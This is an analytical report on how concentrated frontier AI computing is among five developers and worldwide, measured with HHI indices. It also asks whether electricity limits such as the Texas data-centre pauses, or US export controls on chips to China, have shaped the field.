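DeepMind's fleet is the most important source of uncertainty in the index, but only if it is larger than the median estimate. At the low end of its interval, DeepMind would have a third fewer chips than at the median, but the index would be the same. OpenAI would be further ahead of the rest, which would raise the index, while DeepMind would be closer to Anthropic and Meta, which would lower it by the same amount.

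If all five fleets vary at once, with independent log-normal errors, an approximate calculation gives a 90% range of 2,100 to 2,600 for 2025, which corresponds to an effective number between 3.8 and 4.8. Most of the range lies above 2,219 because the five fleets are fairly similar in size, and random errors are more likely to make similar fleets less equal than more equal. The range for 2024 is wider, about 2,100 to 2,800. The 24-point difference between the two years is far smaller than the uncertainty in either, so it is not evidence that concentration changed.

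Two future estimates as precise as the one for 2025 would have to differ by about 300 points to rule out chance with 90% confidence. An increase of that size would take the effective number from 4.5 to 4.0. Some errors, such as a wrong assumption about how Google divides its chips, probably carry over from one year to the next. These would partly cancel out in a comparison, so a somewhat smaller change might be detectable.

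A merger or an exit would change the HHI enough to detect, though people would notice either one without it. When two holders with percentage shares a and b merge, the HHI rises by 2ab. If Anthropic and SpaceXAI had merged at the end of 2025, the index would have risen by 2 × 19.4 × 10.0, or about 390 points. If SpaceXAI had left and nobody had taken over its chips, the index would have risen by about 400 points.

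Gradual changes are harder to detect. OpenAI's computing capacity has grown about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic both expanded their capacity fourfold in a year while the other three developers expanded theirs threefold, the index would rise by about 120 points. At that pace, the total rise would exceed 300 points in roughly two years.

Even Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 is too small to show up. The site has about 280,000 H100e by Epoch AI's later count. Moving that many from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the end-2025 figures raises the HHI by just under 130 points. SpaceX still owns the chips, so a measure based on ownership wouldn't change.

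### The five developers and the rest of the world

An index for the five developers alone measures how evenly computing is divided among them, but not whether their share of the world's AI computing is growing. Calculating that share requires the total number of AI chips in use, which nobody knows well. Epoch AI's two scenarios for the end of 2025 are 16 million and 12 million H100e, depending on the assumed delay between sale and use.

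| Total | Share of the five | Points from the five | Possible HHI for all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five developers only | 100% | 2,219 | 2,219 |
| 12 million H100e in use | 51% | 579 | 580–1,240 |
| 16 million H100e in use | 38% | 325 | 325–970 |

The points fall so quickly because the index squares each share. OpenAI's 28% of the five developers' total adds 809 points, while its 11% of the larger world total adds 119.

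The last column also allows for users outside the five, who have about 62% of the 16 million H100e in use. If that 62% is split among thousands of small users, it adds almost nothing to the HHI, which is then close to 325. This is the usual assumption when the shares are unknown. Akimitsu, for example, keeps unnamed firms in the total but doesn't square their combined share, so his indices are lower bounds.

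An upper bound needs a limit on how large any of these users can be. The size of SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, is probably too low a limit, because Epoch AI's medians imply that Meta's systems for recommending posts and advertisements used about 830,000 H100e and that Google's internal work outside DeepMind used more than 700,000. It is safer to assume that no other user is larger than OpenAI. The HHI would then be highest, at about 970, if there were five more users of OpenAI's size and one smaller one. The same steps give 1,240 if 12 million H100e are in use.

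The true values are probably well below these upper bounds, since the world is unlikely to have several more users as large as OpenAI. Epoch AI lists some likely candidates for the remainder: smaller language-model developers, companies that run open models, and AI for images, biology and robotics. Microsoft's and Amazon's own models also use an unknown amount.

The combined share of the five is uncertain too. If the errors in the estimates of their fleets are independent, their total is roughly 5.2 to 7.4 million H100e, which is 33–46% of a world total of 16 million or 43–62% of a world total of 12 million. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that the five probably had less than half of the world's AI computing, which is reasonable but not certain.

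The five leading developers' share of the world's AI computing probably grew in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled that year to 20 million H100e sold, which implies about 6.7 million a year earlier. On that basis, the five's share of all computing sold rose from about 22% to 31%, and their contribution to the HHI doubled from about 105 to 210 points. The uncertainty ranges for the two shares, about 18–28% and 26–37%, overlap only slightly. The index for the five alone did not change over the same year, so computing did not become less equally divided among them.

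The trend may continue. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing, and their computing grows fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch AI calls this "naïve", because growth at that rate would eventually require far more spending on chips than the world is likely to afford. But the illustration shows that an index based on the world total could rise sharply in a few years, even if the same five developers remained.

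### Who owns the chips

Ownership of AI computing has become more concentrated since early 2024. Epoch AI finds that the five hyperscalers owned 63% of the world's total in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the last quarter of 2025.

An earlier version of Epoch AI's comparison put the share lower, at about 60% at the start of 2024 and about two thirds in the latest data. Much of the difference seems to come from a correction. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, once for Oracle and once for "Other" owners, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Removing the duplicates cut the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%, which alone would raise a share of two thirds to about 70%. Comparing the old 60% with the new 71% would therefore overstate the increase by about three percentage points.

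The increase may be slowing, though Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of its comparison because the data weren't final. In the quarter to January 2026, the five accounted for slightly over half of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of over 55% for the past year as a whole. NVIDIA said that its other customers had led growth. These shares are incomplete evidence, because Google and Amazon also use large numbers of their own chips, which don't appear in NVIDIA's revenue.

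The published shares are enough to put bounds on an HHI for owners:

- Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about 25% of the world's AI computing, which adds 625 points.
- Meta's 2.31 million H100e are about 11.5%, which adds 130.
- Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have the other 34.5% of the hyperscalers' 71%. They add about 400 points if they are equal, and about 715 if one of them is as large as Google and another has the rest.
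- Owners outside the five have 29%. They add at most 145 points if none has more than 5%.

The HHI for owners is therefore between about 1,150 and 1,600, equivalent to having six to nine owners of equal size. If 16 million H100e are in use, this whole range is above any plausible HHI for users. Ownership is probably more concentrated than use because cloud companies rent their chips to many customers. If only 12 million are in use, the two ranges overlap slightly, so this conclusion is less certain.

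The owners' index is more relevant to a newcomer that needs to rent, but it doesn't show how many of the owners' chips are available. If OpenAI has leased a chip for five years, no one else can use it during that time.

### Two papers with very different results

Two papers from 2026 calculate HHIs for the AI industry, and their results seem to contradict each other. Akimitsu finds extreme concentration in the supply of chips and much less among the companies that offer models. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, by Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, finds an HHI of only 0.054 for computing and hardware. The paper uses shares between 0 and 1 instead of percentages, so this is 540 on the usual scale.

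| What the shares measure | Source | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip packaging | Akimitsu | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | Akimitsu | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud infrastructure revenue | Akimitsu | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of models on OpenRouter | Akimitsu | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Business relationships in computing and hardware | Cen and colleagues | 540 | 18.4 |
| Number of models released in 2025 | Akimitsu | about 490 | 20 |
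| Business relationships involving models | Cen and colleagues | 360 | 27.6 |

The figures for chip supply are the most reliable in Akimitsu's paper for judging concentration. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, the step that joins a chip's processor to its memory. Its share alone contributes 90², or 8,100, to the HHI. If a single rival did the other 10%, the HHI would be 8,200, so the unknown shares can add at most about 100 points. They matter much more for users of AI chips, where they could triple the HHI.

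Akimitsu's figure for model use comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. On 20 July 2026 the largest provider there had 19% of usage, and no other reached 16%. This is good evidence that OpenRouter's customers spread their usage widely, but much weaker evidence about the whole market, because people who use ChatGPT directly don't go through OpenRouter. Akimitsu warns that the figure is a snapshot of one platform.

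Shares of activity on OpenRouter can differ widely from shares of computing power. Chinese models accounted for about 66% of activity on the platform in July 2026, but Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing power. Many Chinese models are open, so companies elsewhere can run them on their own chips, and a developer can have a large share of usage while owning few chips itself.

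Results also depend on whether shares are calculated by company or by country. Akimitsu's HHI, based on the number of models released, has stayed near 500 for developers, but for countries it rose from about 2,980 in 2023 to 5,540 in 2026. The 2026 figure is based on only 23 models. A country-level HHI for the five fleets in Epoch AI's data would be 10,000, since all five developers are American.

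Cen and colleagues instead measure each organisation's share of all relationships in a network of business deals, counted by month. They began with 36 developers of large models and searched Google for news about these developers' partnerships, investments and other deals since November 2022. A language model then extracted the relationships from more than 13,000 documents. Every relationship counts equally, so a contract for a gigawatt of chips has the same weight as a small pilot project.

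As a result, a company that supplies almost everyone with something essential can have a small share. In the part of the network covering supplies of goods and services, TSMC has 158 relationships, fewer than the 170 of IREN, an infrastructure company that is much less critical. TSMC sells mostly to chip designers, which then deal with everyone else. Cen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect revenue-based shares to show higher concentration.

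Their dataset is useful for finding out who depends on whom, and it appears fairly accurate. They tried to verify 50 randomly chosen relationships by hand. They confirmed 45, found one with the wrong status and could no longer check the other four. But an HHI of 0.054 is not evidence that AI computing is spread among 18 equal companies.

The paper also contains an example of two measures that lead to opposite conclusions. Cen and colleagues report that the Gini coefficient of their network, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (all holders are equal) to 1 (one holder has everything), has risen over time, and they conclude that concentration is rising. But they also report that the effective number has risen, which means that concentration as measured by the HHI has fallen. Both can happen when many small organisations join a network. The newcomers increase inequality because they are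 so much smaller than the leaders, but they also reduce the leaders' shares of the total. The HHI is the better choice for tracking frontier developers, because the arrival of a hundred tiny organisations has little bearing on who can train the largest models.

### Why merger thresholds don't apply

US competition authorities treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The five developers' HHI is 2,219, but any group of five companies would exceed the threshold, because its HHI can't be lower than 2,000. The choice of five developers therefore determines the result. If the HHI is calculated from shares of all the world's chips instead, every possible value in the earlier table is below 1,800, but that doesn't prove that competition is healthy either.

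The threshold is meant for markets in which customers can switch between sellers, and it is normally applied to shares of sales. Chips are an input to a developer's product. Two developers with equal fleets can have very different revenues, and both use much of their fleets for research that no customer pays for directly. Cloud computing is closer to an ordinary market, but the owners' index also includes chips that Google and Meta would not rent out.

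Even in a properly defined market, the HHI doesn't measure market power. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can rise because efficient companies win customers, so it matters why it rose. Similarly, the five developers' HHI for chips might rise because smaller developers couldn't get electricity, but it might also rise because they had less money or had found ways to manage with fewer chips.

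### A protocol for tracking concentration

The index is most useful as a series that someone calculates in the same way every year. The following rules would make the results comparable:

- Measure the H100e that each developer has running on 31 December, including chips it rents and excluding chips it rents out to others. Epoch AI considers H100e most accurate for training, which is the use that matters here. Publish each developer's IT power as well where it is known, because a developer with newer chips can have a larger share of computing than of power.
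- Name the developers in the index and keep them in it from year to year. Add a newcomer when its fleet reaches half the size of the fifth largest (about 300,000 H100e at the end of 2025), and publish the index with and without it for that year. If two developers merge, do the same. Epoch AI already expects to group SpaceXAI with Cursor, which SpaceX bought in 2026.
- Decide how to treat chips that cloud companies use to serve a developer's models. Including Microsoft's for OpenAI could raise the 2025 index to about 2,330.
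- Publish one index for the developers alone and another for the whole world, and state the total behind each. For the world, show results for delays of both one and two quarters between sale and use, with a lower and an upper bound for the unknown users.
- Calculate the interval from Epoch AI's simulations, whose code is public, by working out the index separately in each simulated case. Combining the published intervals afterwards, as in the rough ranges above, ignores errors that several developers share. To compare two years, calculate the change within each simulated case, and report a rise or fall only if at least 95% of the cases agree on the direction.
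- Update the users' index once a year, since most of Epoch AI's estimates are for the end of the year. The owners' index can be quarterly. Epoch AI publishes each quarter's new purchases as well as the total stock, and purchases show a change of direction sooner.
- Recalculate every earlier year whenever the source data change, and keep a copy of each version. Otherwise a correction like the one for Oracle's chips will look like a change in who owns them.

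## What would show that electricity has shaped the field

If the concentration index for the five developers' fleets rose by 300 points over the next two years, the change would probably be too large to be due to chance, but it wouldn't show that electricity was the cause. A shortage of chips or good researchers, expensive capital, or fast revenue growth at one or two developers could have the same effect.

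Electricity has shaped the field if quicker access to power would give some developer a different share of frontier computing, with the same money, chips and staff. Nobody can observe this directly, but the possible causes of a developer's share leave different evidence, and researchers can compare places where rules restrict power with places where they don't.

### What each cause predicts

| Cause | Who gains share | What else should happen |
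|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Developers with access to sites that already have power | Chips wait for power, and powered space becomes more expensive relative to chips |
| Chips | Developers with early orders or their own chip designs | Powered buildings wait for chips, and suppliers of scarce parts sell out |
| Capital | Developers with rich parent companies or large funding rounds | Sites and chips are available, but newcomers can't finance them |
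| Revenue | Developers whose sales grow fastest | Computing follows sales within months, wherever the sites are |
| Talent | Developers with strong research teams | Other companies have large fleets but no competitive models |

Several causes can operate at once, and the effect of electricity is especially hard to separate from that of capital. Early access to power adds less than a tenth to the cost of a site, so rich developers can usually pay to skip the queue. Scarce power would then widen the gap between rich and poor developers, as would a shortage of capital. A fair test would compare developers with similar funding but different access to powered sites.

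Revenue explains a lot of recent growth without reference to electricity. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic's spending on computing would double in the following quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. But revenue doesn't explain how Anthropic added capacity. A company would pay a high price for a running site like Colossus 1 if either powered sites or chips were scarce, because the site came with both power and chips.

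The rise in GPU-hour prices in early 2026 is just as ambiguous, because the price covers both the chip and the powered building. Separate prices for each would be more informative. If power is the limit, the rent for powered space without chips should rise, and unused chips should become easier to buy. If chips are the limit, chip prices should rise, and owners of empty powered buildings should have to lower rents.

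Talent may be part of the reason why Microsoft and Amazon have no known frontier model. A lack of electricity clearly isn't.

### Signs that power is the limit

If power is short, companies will have chips that they can't switch on. There is no public count of such chips, and Epoch AI assumes the delay between sale and use rather than measuring it. A count of idle chips could also mislead, because it would rise with sales. If the total stock of chips sold grows by a factor g each year and the delay is L years, the share not yet running is

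share waiting = 1 − g^(−L)

If the stock of chips triples every year, 24% of all chips are waiting when the delay is one quarter, and 42% when it is two. If the delay stayed constant, the number of waiting chips would also triple every year, even if power was no harder to get. A longer delay, particularly in regions with slow grid connections, would suggest that electricity has shaped the field. CoreWeave's installation time fell during 2025, which is evidence against this.

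Finished buildings without a connection would be easier to find, because satellites can show a complete roof and idle cooling fans. Nobody seems to have published a count of these either. *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), by the energy research firm Rystad Energy, offers indirect evidence that connections are not the main cause of delay. It finds that slow construction will push nearly a third of the US capacity Rystad expects for 2027–28 past its planned year. But a developer that expects a late connection has little reason to hurry the building, so some slow construction may result from slow connections.

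The Stargate campus at Abilene was also late, for reasons that aren't public. Oracle told investors on 10 September that six of the eight buildings were ready (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). At 147 MW each, they would draw about 880 MW of facility power, still less than the 1 GW Epoch AI had forecast for July.

The sign with the most evidence is a premium for sites with power, though the figures vary enormously. Core Scientific paid about $1 million per megawatt for its contracts in Oklahoma. Raman (2026), in *Texas Greenlights 2GW Data Center Without Naming the Grid's Cost*, writes that data-centre operators price grid access at about $25 million per megawatt. Building a site and filling it with chips costs roughly $30 million per megawatt, so Raman's figure probably includes much more than the connection.

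Share prices also suggest that investors value grid connections. Shares in IREN, which rents out AI computing, rose 7% after ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, provisionally put the company's 2 GW Sweetwater site in the most advanced group of projects. IREN calls grid connections the industry's scarcest input, but it has an interest in saying so.

The stock market's reaction to the Texas election of 3 November 2026 fits less well with a premium for existing connections. The winner, Gina Hinojosa, had promised to pause approvals of new data centres, which should have made existing connections more valuable. But Tiarsmith (2026) found in *Texas Blue Wave Could Threaten 27% Of Planned U.S. Data Center Power* that, among companies that rent out AI computing, shares of those with the largest Texas operations fell the most the next morning. IREN lost 5.9% and CoreWeave 5.4%. Investors may have cared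 more about these companies' unbuilt projects than about the scarcity value of their running ones. A proper study would compare each company's fall with its running and planned megawatts in Texas.

The most direct evidence would be a developer that has money and chips but no site with enough power to run them. Executives of the largest companies have described something close to this. Gillett quotes Mark Zuckerberg saying that Meta would build bigger training clusters "if we could get the energy to do it", and Jensen Huang saying that every future data centre will be "power-limited". If Zuckerberg is right, electricity has limited the size of Meta's clusters but hasn't excluded Meta from frontier training. A newcomer would be a better test. Thinking Machines expects at least 1 GW of NVIDIA systems from early 2027, so it should soon be clear whether the company has a powered site for them.

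There is good evidence that companies choose sites where they can get power quickly. SpaceXAI opened its Memphis site with portable turbines. Chevron plans a gas plant in West Texas solely for a Microsoft data centre, so the data centre needs no approval from the grid operator, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). Rystad Energy says about half of the capacity planned in Texas will generate at least some of its own power. But Texas also has cheap gas, plenty of land and local tax breaks. Speed would be a more convincing explanation if developers also chose places where connections were fast but everything else was worse.

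### Memory and packaging were scarce too

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) is the strongest evidence that something other than electricity limited AI computing in 2025. An AI chip needs three scarce components: a processor made with the most advanced methods, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds data to it, and advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimated the share of the world's supply of each that went to the four leading US chip designers (NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon) in each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

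- Packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's output. TSMC then expanded, and their share fell to 80–85%.
- Memory became the limit in 2025. The four took nearly all of the world's HBM in the second half of the year, partly because they needed more for each chip and partly because export controls had shut out Chinese buyers.
- Advanced processors were a softer limit. The four used only about 11% of the supply, so they could outbid makers of phones and PCs for more.

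Spending on components shows the same shift. It rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. All three major HBM suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to continue through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three.

Chip orders rose and memory makers ran short of stock. If electricity had been the main limit on the whole industry, buyers should have run out of places to install chips and ordered fewer, leaving memory makers with stock to sell. Buyers as a group evidently expected to find power for every chip they could get, and CoreWeave's shorter installation time suggests that at least one of them found it. Some may still have bought chips early to keep their place in the queue, then left them uninstalled until power was available.

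When a memory shortage limits how many chips are made, access to electricity can still determine who uses them. Suppose two developers can each pay for 100,000 chips, but only 100,000 are available and only one developer has a site with the power to run them. That developer would get the chips, because the other couldn't use them. More power in 2025 would therefore mostly have changed who used the chips and where, rather than how many there were.

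Power could also replace chips as the main limit before 2028, if memory makers catch up while grid connections still take years. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* covers four designers up to the end of 2025, so the continued shortage of memory is a forecast. In late 2026, Zeitlin reported in *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* that Brandt Vermillion, a Texas specialist at the energy analysts Modo Energy, still considered getting enough chips a bigger concern than a pause that spares permitted projects.

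### The Texas pause

A natural experiment is an event that affects some companies and not others, for reasons that have little to do with the companies. Rules that ration electricity can be natural experiments because they change companies' access to it without directly changing their funding, chips or staff. The largest so far began in Texas on 3 August 2026, when Governor Abbott (2026), who was seeking re-election, ordered an audit of all data centres applying to connect to the ERCOT grid.

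ERCOT had been about to sort large projects for Batch Zero, its first group study of grid connections. It paused the sorting and the study, and stopped letting new data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more start drawing power. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator, TCEQ, to stop issuing permits for data centres.

The two pauses cover different projects. According to KERA News, the grid pause mostly applies to about 300 large data-centre projects. Several groups are exempt or probably exempt:

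- Data centres of 25 to 75 MW only have to complete a survey. There are more than 150 of these, and Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) puts their total at about 8.8 GW.
- Data centres with their own power plants and no connection to the ERCOT grid don't need its approval.
- About 50 counties, including El Paso and parts of the Panhandle, are outside ERCOT's area. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) says projects there may not be subject to the order.

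The permit pause narrowed these exemptions. It also covered permits for power generation, so a site with its own gas plant could avoid the grid pause and still have to wait for a permit (National Law Review, *Texas Pauses All Environmental Permitting for Data Centers*, 2026).

Both pauses were weaker than they sounded. The law firm Gibson Dunn wrote that Abbott's order was "not a moratorium". ERCOT had always planned to verify that projects were ready to build, but it now had to finish doing so before the study instead of alongside it. As of late August, it hadn't changed the April 2027 date for the study's results. The permit pause had gaps too. Kern cites a report by the campaign groups FracTracker and Public Citizen that, within days of the order, TCEQ mailed preliminary approvals for three gas projects meant to supply data centres. Abbott's press secretary denied that TCEQ had approved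 any permits. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that TCEQ suspended the permits that had got through and shut down its automated filing system.

The permit pause lasted eight weeks. TCEQ resumed normal reviews on 16 November, after Abbott lost the election. The first permit afterwards appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data centre at Starbase in South Texas. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* describes the permit as an air pollution permit.

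National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause. ERCOT's reports on the audit are due on 10 December, and the state's utility regulator plans to discuss them a week later. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January and has promised a new pause until the legislature passes stricter rules.

ERCOT conditionally resumed the sorting in September. It put 204 projects with 66.4 GW in its top group, "base load", and 158 with 127.9 GW in a group that needs further study. It excluded 373 projects with 302.2 GW. The top group exceeds the 50 GW that Epoch AI and EPRI considered plausible for all US AI sites in 2030, so the sorting is unlikely to leave Texas short of candidates for a frontier training site. However, Raman points out that a place in the top group doesn't guarantee that anyone will build the substations and lines a project needs.

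Estimates of the delay depend on which projects they count. Walton (2026), in *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*, reports BloombergNEF's warning that Hinojosa's August pause put a fifth of planned US data-centre capacity at risk of delay. Rystad Energy expects the pause to delay about 3 GW if it lasts until new rules take effect in September 2027. That is 2.5% of the 121 GW that Rystad expects the United States to add from 2027 to 2030. The estimates differ so much because many announced projects would never open anyway, and Rystad has already discounted those.

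There is no sign so far that either pause has kept a developer out of frontier training. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene's last two buildings, which OpenAI uses, came online around 1 November, during the grid pause, but Oracle hasn't confirmed this. If they did, they may have relied on the campus's gas plant or on an approval from before August. The audit could have produced valuable data, since Abbott asked for every project's ownership and plans for on-site power, but ERCOT intends to publish the survey results only as totals.

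### Virginia's price for a place in the queue

Virginia is about to ration power with financial requirements instead of a pause. Large customers that sign contracts from January 2027 will have to commit to 14 years and provide collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, according to Rystad Energy. For a 1 GW site, the collateral could reach $1.5 billion, or 5% of what it costs to build and equip the site. Texas requires much less, at an earlier stage. A place in Batch Zero requires $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1 GW site, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

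The Virginia rule is a bigger obstacle for a start-up than for Google, because a young company may not be able to promise 14 years of payments. But it should also remove speculative projects, as Exelon's similar contracts did, which could speed up connections for the rest. If newcomers sign fewer contracts after January while well-funded companies sign as many as before, the rule has concentrated access to power. The immediate cause would be newcomers' lack of capital, but they would have to make such a long commitment only because power was scarce enough to ration.

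Finding states to compare with Virginia will be difficult. Rystad says such requirements already apply in states with over half of planned US capacity, and that pending or promised rules would raise that share to about three quarters. Local rules also make comparison harder. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* mentions a September vote in Loudoun County, Virginia, to pause new applications.

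### A comparison with invented numbers

Difference-in-differences is a common way to measure the effect of such rules. It compares the change in a group that a rule affects with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Average IT power added per developer | Year before the pause | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers with most new sites in Texas | 1,000 MW | 1,100 MW | +100 MW |
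| Three developers with most new sites elsewhere | 800 MW | 1,200 MW | +400 MW |

The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(1,100 − 1,000) − (1,200 − 800) = −300 MW

In this example, the pause reduced each Texas-based builder's growth by 300 MW in a year. A before-and-after comparison would have missed this, because both groups grew. The estimate assumes that the Texas group would otherwise have added 400 MW, as the other group did. If it would instead have grown by the same percentage (50%), it would have reached 1,500 MW, and the reduction would be 400 MW. Percentages are usually more suitable for AI computing, because it grows by multiples.

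With so few frontier developers, even a clear result could be due to chance. Five developers form ten possible pairs, so if the pause had no effect and every pair was equally likely to do worst, the two Texas builders would still rank as the bottom two one time in ten. With three affected developers out of six, the chance would be one in twenty.

Individual projects provide more data. Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* reports that six large projects in Texas were due to start drawing power in the first quarter of 2027, and up to 17 in the second. A researcher could compare their delays with those of similar projects elsewhere. But these projects share one grid operator, one state government and many of the same suppliers, so they provide much less information than the same number spread across different states would.

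Projects that move between states can also distort the result. If a 200 MW project moves from Texas to Ohio, Texas loses 200 MW and Ohio gains 200 MW, so a comparison of the two states shows an effect of −400 MW even though the national total is unchanged. Mondaq's lawyers advised clients in August to consider alternatives that avoid ERCOT's process, so some projects may well have moved. Comparing developers' total capacity avoids this problem, because a developer's total stays the same when it moves a project. Total capacity is also the better measure of who can train a frontier model.

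Companies often act before a rule takes effect. Projects had to post security for Batch Zero by 24 July, ten days before the pause, and Abbott had signalled stricter rules in June. Rystad notes that Hinojosa's promise also gives some developers reason to apply early for the stormwater permits they need to clear land. If companies rush to get approvals before a pause, the year before it will look unusually good and the year after unusually bad. Starting the comparison before June 2026 would reduce this bias.

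KSAT's *Industry warns of blackouts, economic woes if Texas overreacts* (2026) reports that the pause also left other Texas industries unsure when they could connect to the grid, so new factories there are a poor comparison for data centres. OpenAI's large Texas site uses NVIDIA chips, while Google relies mostly on its own, so a memory shortage that hit NVIDIA's customers harder could also look like an effect of the pause.

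One check is to run the same calculation with a false date, such as August 2025. If that also shows a large effect, the groups were already growing at different rates. Another is to compare data centres in Texas that were waiting for ERCOT with exempt ones that have their own gas plants. If both had the same delays, something other than the grid pause was probably responsible, though the eight-week permit pause could account for a short delay.

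### When scarce power spreads capacity

Scarce power doesn't necessarily concentrate ownership. When power connections are hard to get, anyone who already has one can rent out capacity that others need. That is how bitcoin miners such as Core Scientific moved into AI hosting, and how SpaceX could charge Anthropic so much for Colossus 1. IREN's 2 GW in Texas is more than Epoch AI attributes to any single site today, although most of it has yet to be built and powered.

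Ownership can therefore become less concentrated while use becomes more concentrated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five large owners each have 14% of the world's AI computing, which adds 980 points to the HHI for owners. Each then loses two percentage points to small owners that have scarce grid connections. If ten small owners go from 0% to 1% each, the total falls by 250 points to 730. If two developers rent all the capacity that the small owners gained, and each go from 10% to 15% of the world's use, they add the same 250 points to the HHI for users.

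This hadn't happened on a large scale by the end of 2025, because the hyperscalers' share of ownership was still rising. Longer grid queues may make it more likely. Rules like Virginia's make it less likely, because they mostly burden companies that secure a connection before they have a tenant.

### Results that would settle it

These results would be good evidence that electricity has shaped the field, especially in combination:

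- A developer with funding and delivered chips falls behind similar developers while it waits for power, then catches up after it connects.
- The delay between delivery and use grows in regions with slow connections but not elsewhere.
- Rents for powered buildings rise much faster than chip prices.
- Developers that relied on Texas lose share even after adjusting for their chips and revenue, and can't make up the loss by moving or renting.

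Other results would count against it:

- Powered buildings stand empty because their owners can't get chips.
- Developers' shares of computing follow their revenue equally closely in restricted and unrestricted regions.
- Newcomers with enough money keep finding sites to rent within months.
- Texas projects open late, but the developers behind them keep their share of total computing.

Finding no effect in the Texas comparison would not by itself be strong evidence against the claim. The pause may be too short, or let too many projects through, to cause much delay, so we would expect a small effect even if power mattered a great deal. A longer pause under Hinojosa would be a better test.

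The existing data cover too short a period to show whether electricity has shaped the field. Checking whether developers were on parallel paths before the pause requires at least three earlier observations, and Epoch AI's estimates for all five fleets cover only the ends of 2024 and 2025. Researchers could use satellite images to reconstruct quarterly figures for sites back to early 2024. Delays to the first 23 Texas projects should be visible by late 2027. Effects on developers will take longer to appear, because most Batch Zero projects won't get study results before April 2027 and then have to be built. Rystad expects most of the capacity delayed by a new Texas pause to be running by the end of 2030, so the data would have to extend to then to distinguish a temporary delay from a lasting loss of share.

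## What would show that export controls have shaped the field

US export controls restrict the AI chips that Chinese companies can buy, much as the Texas pauses restricted electricity. Researchers can study the two limits separately in China, because it is short of chips but builds power quickly. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) lists power for data centres among the areas where China is catching up fastest. The comparison is complicated because Chinese developers also have less money than American ones, and their own government limits imports of American chips.

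### The rules since October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips, supercomputers and chip-making equipment to China, as Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) explains. NVIDIA then designed two chips for China, the A800 and the H800. They had about the same arithmetic speed as its A100 and H100 but slower links to other chips, which kept them outside the rule.

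BIS closed that gap a year later. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), it replaced the limit on link speed with one on performance density, a chip's speed relative to its area. It also added 13 organisations to the Entity List, which names companies that need a licence to receive US technology. NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but plenty of memory bandwidth.

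In January 2025 BIS published the AI diffusion rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Eighteen allies could import chips without limit, while China and 22 other countries under arms embargoes could expect refusals. Every other country had a default allowance of about 50,000 H100s (790 million in BIS's unit of processing performance). In May, when companies would have had to start complying, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025).

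The rules on selling the H20 to China also changed repeatedly. BIS required a licence for it from April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. NVIDIA and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China, according to CEIC's *China-US chip trade amid Nvidia's Trump deal*. China then restricted H20 imports. As of September 2026, the United States still banned sales of the H100 and the Blackwell generation to China, but allowed sales of the H20 and the faster H200 case by case, with a 25% tariff on the H200. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* adds that China had made official exceptions to its own limits for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

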